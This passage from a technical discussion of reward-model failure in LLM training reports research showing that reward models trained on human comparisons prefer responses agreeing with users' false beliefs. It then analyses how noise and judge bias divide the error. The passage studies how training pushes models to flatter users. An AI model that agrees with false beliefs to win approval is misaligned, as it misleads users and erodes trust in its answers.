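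The opposing view is that the main bottleneck is how well we understand the people or models that provide the labels. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models* lists misspecified preference models as a separate failure category. Shapira and colleagues found direct evidence of a shared bias in three public reward models trained on human comparisons. For each prompt in which a user expressed a false belief or challenged a correct answer, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three models, which ranged from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

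Choosing the best of several responses made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Some of the reward gap may come from style, since the instructions that produced agreement also encouraged a supportive tone. Still, collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not remove a preference the raters really have. Shapira and colleagues suggest that having people label answers to their own prompts makes the problem worse, but they haven't tested this. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent training from increasing it, but using the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

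The number of labels determines whether noise or bias causes more of the error. In the biased-judge example, noise causes most of it below about 55,000 labels and bias causes most of it above that. If the same values applied to UltraFeedback's 240,000 GPT-4 ratings, noise would contribute 0.004 to the excess error and bias 0.02. Unlimited further ratings from GPT-4 would then reduce the total only from 0.024 to 0.02.

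A thousand accurate labels would be more useful if we knew which features the judge's bias involved. Suppose it involves only ten, such as length and tone. We can subtract the judge-trained score from each accurate label and fit the difference with those ten features. This replaces the bias of 0.02 with an estimation error of about 0.01 and reduces the total error to about 0.014. If the bias could involve any of the 4,096 features, a thousand labels would be too few to determine a unique correction.
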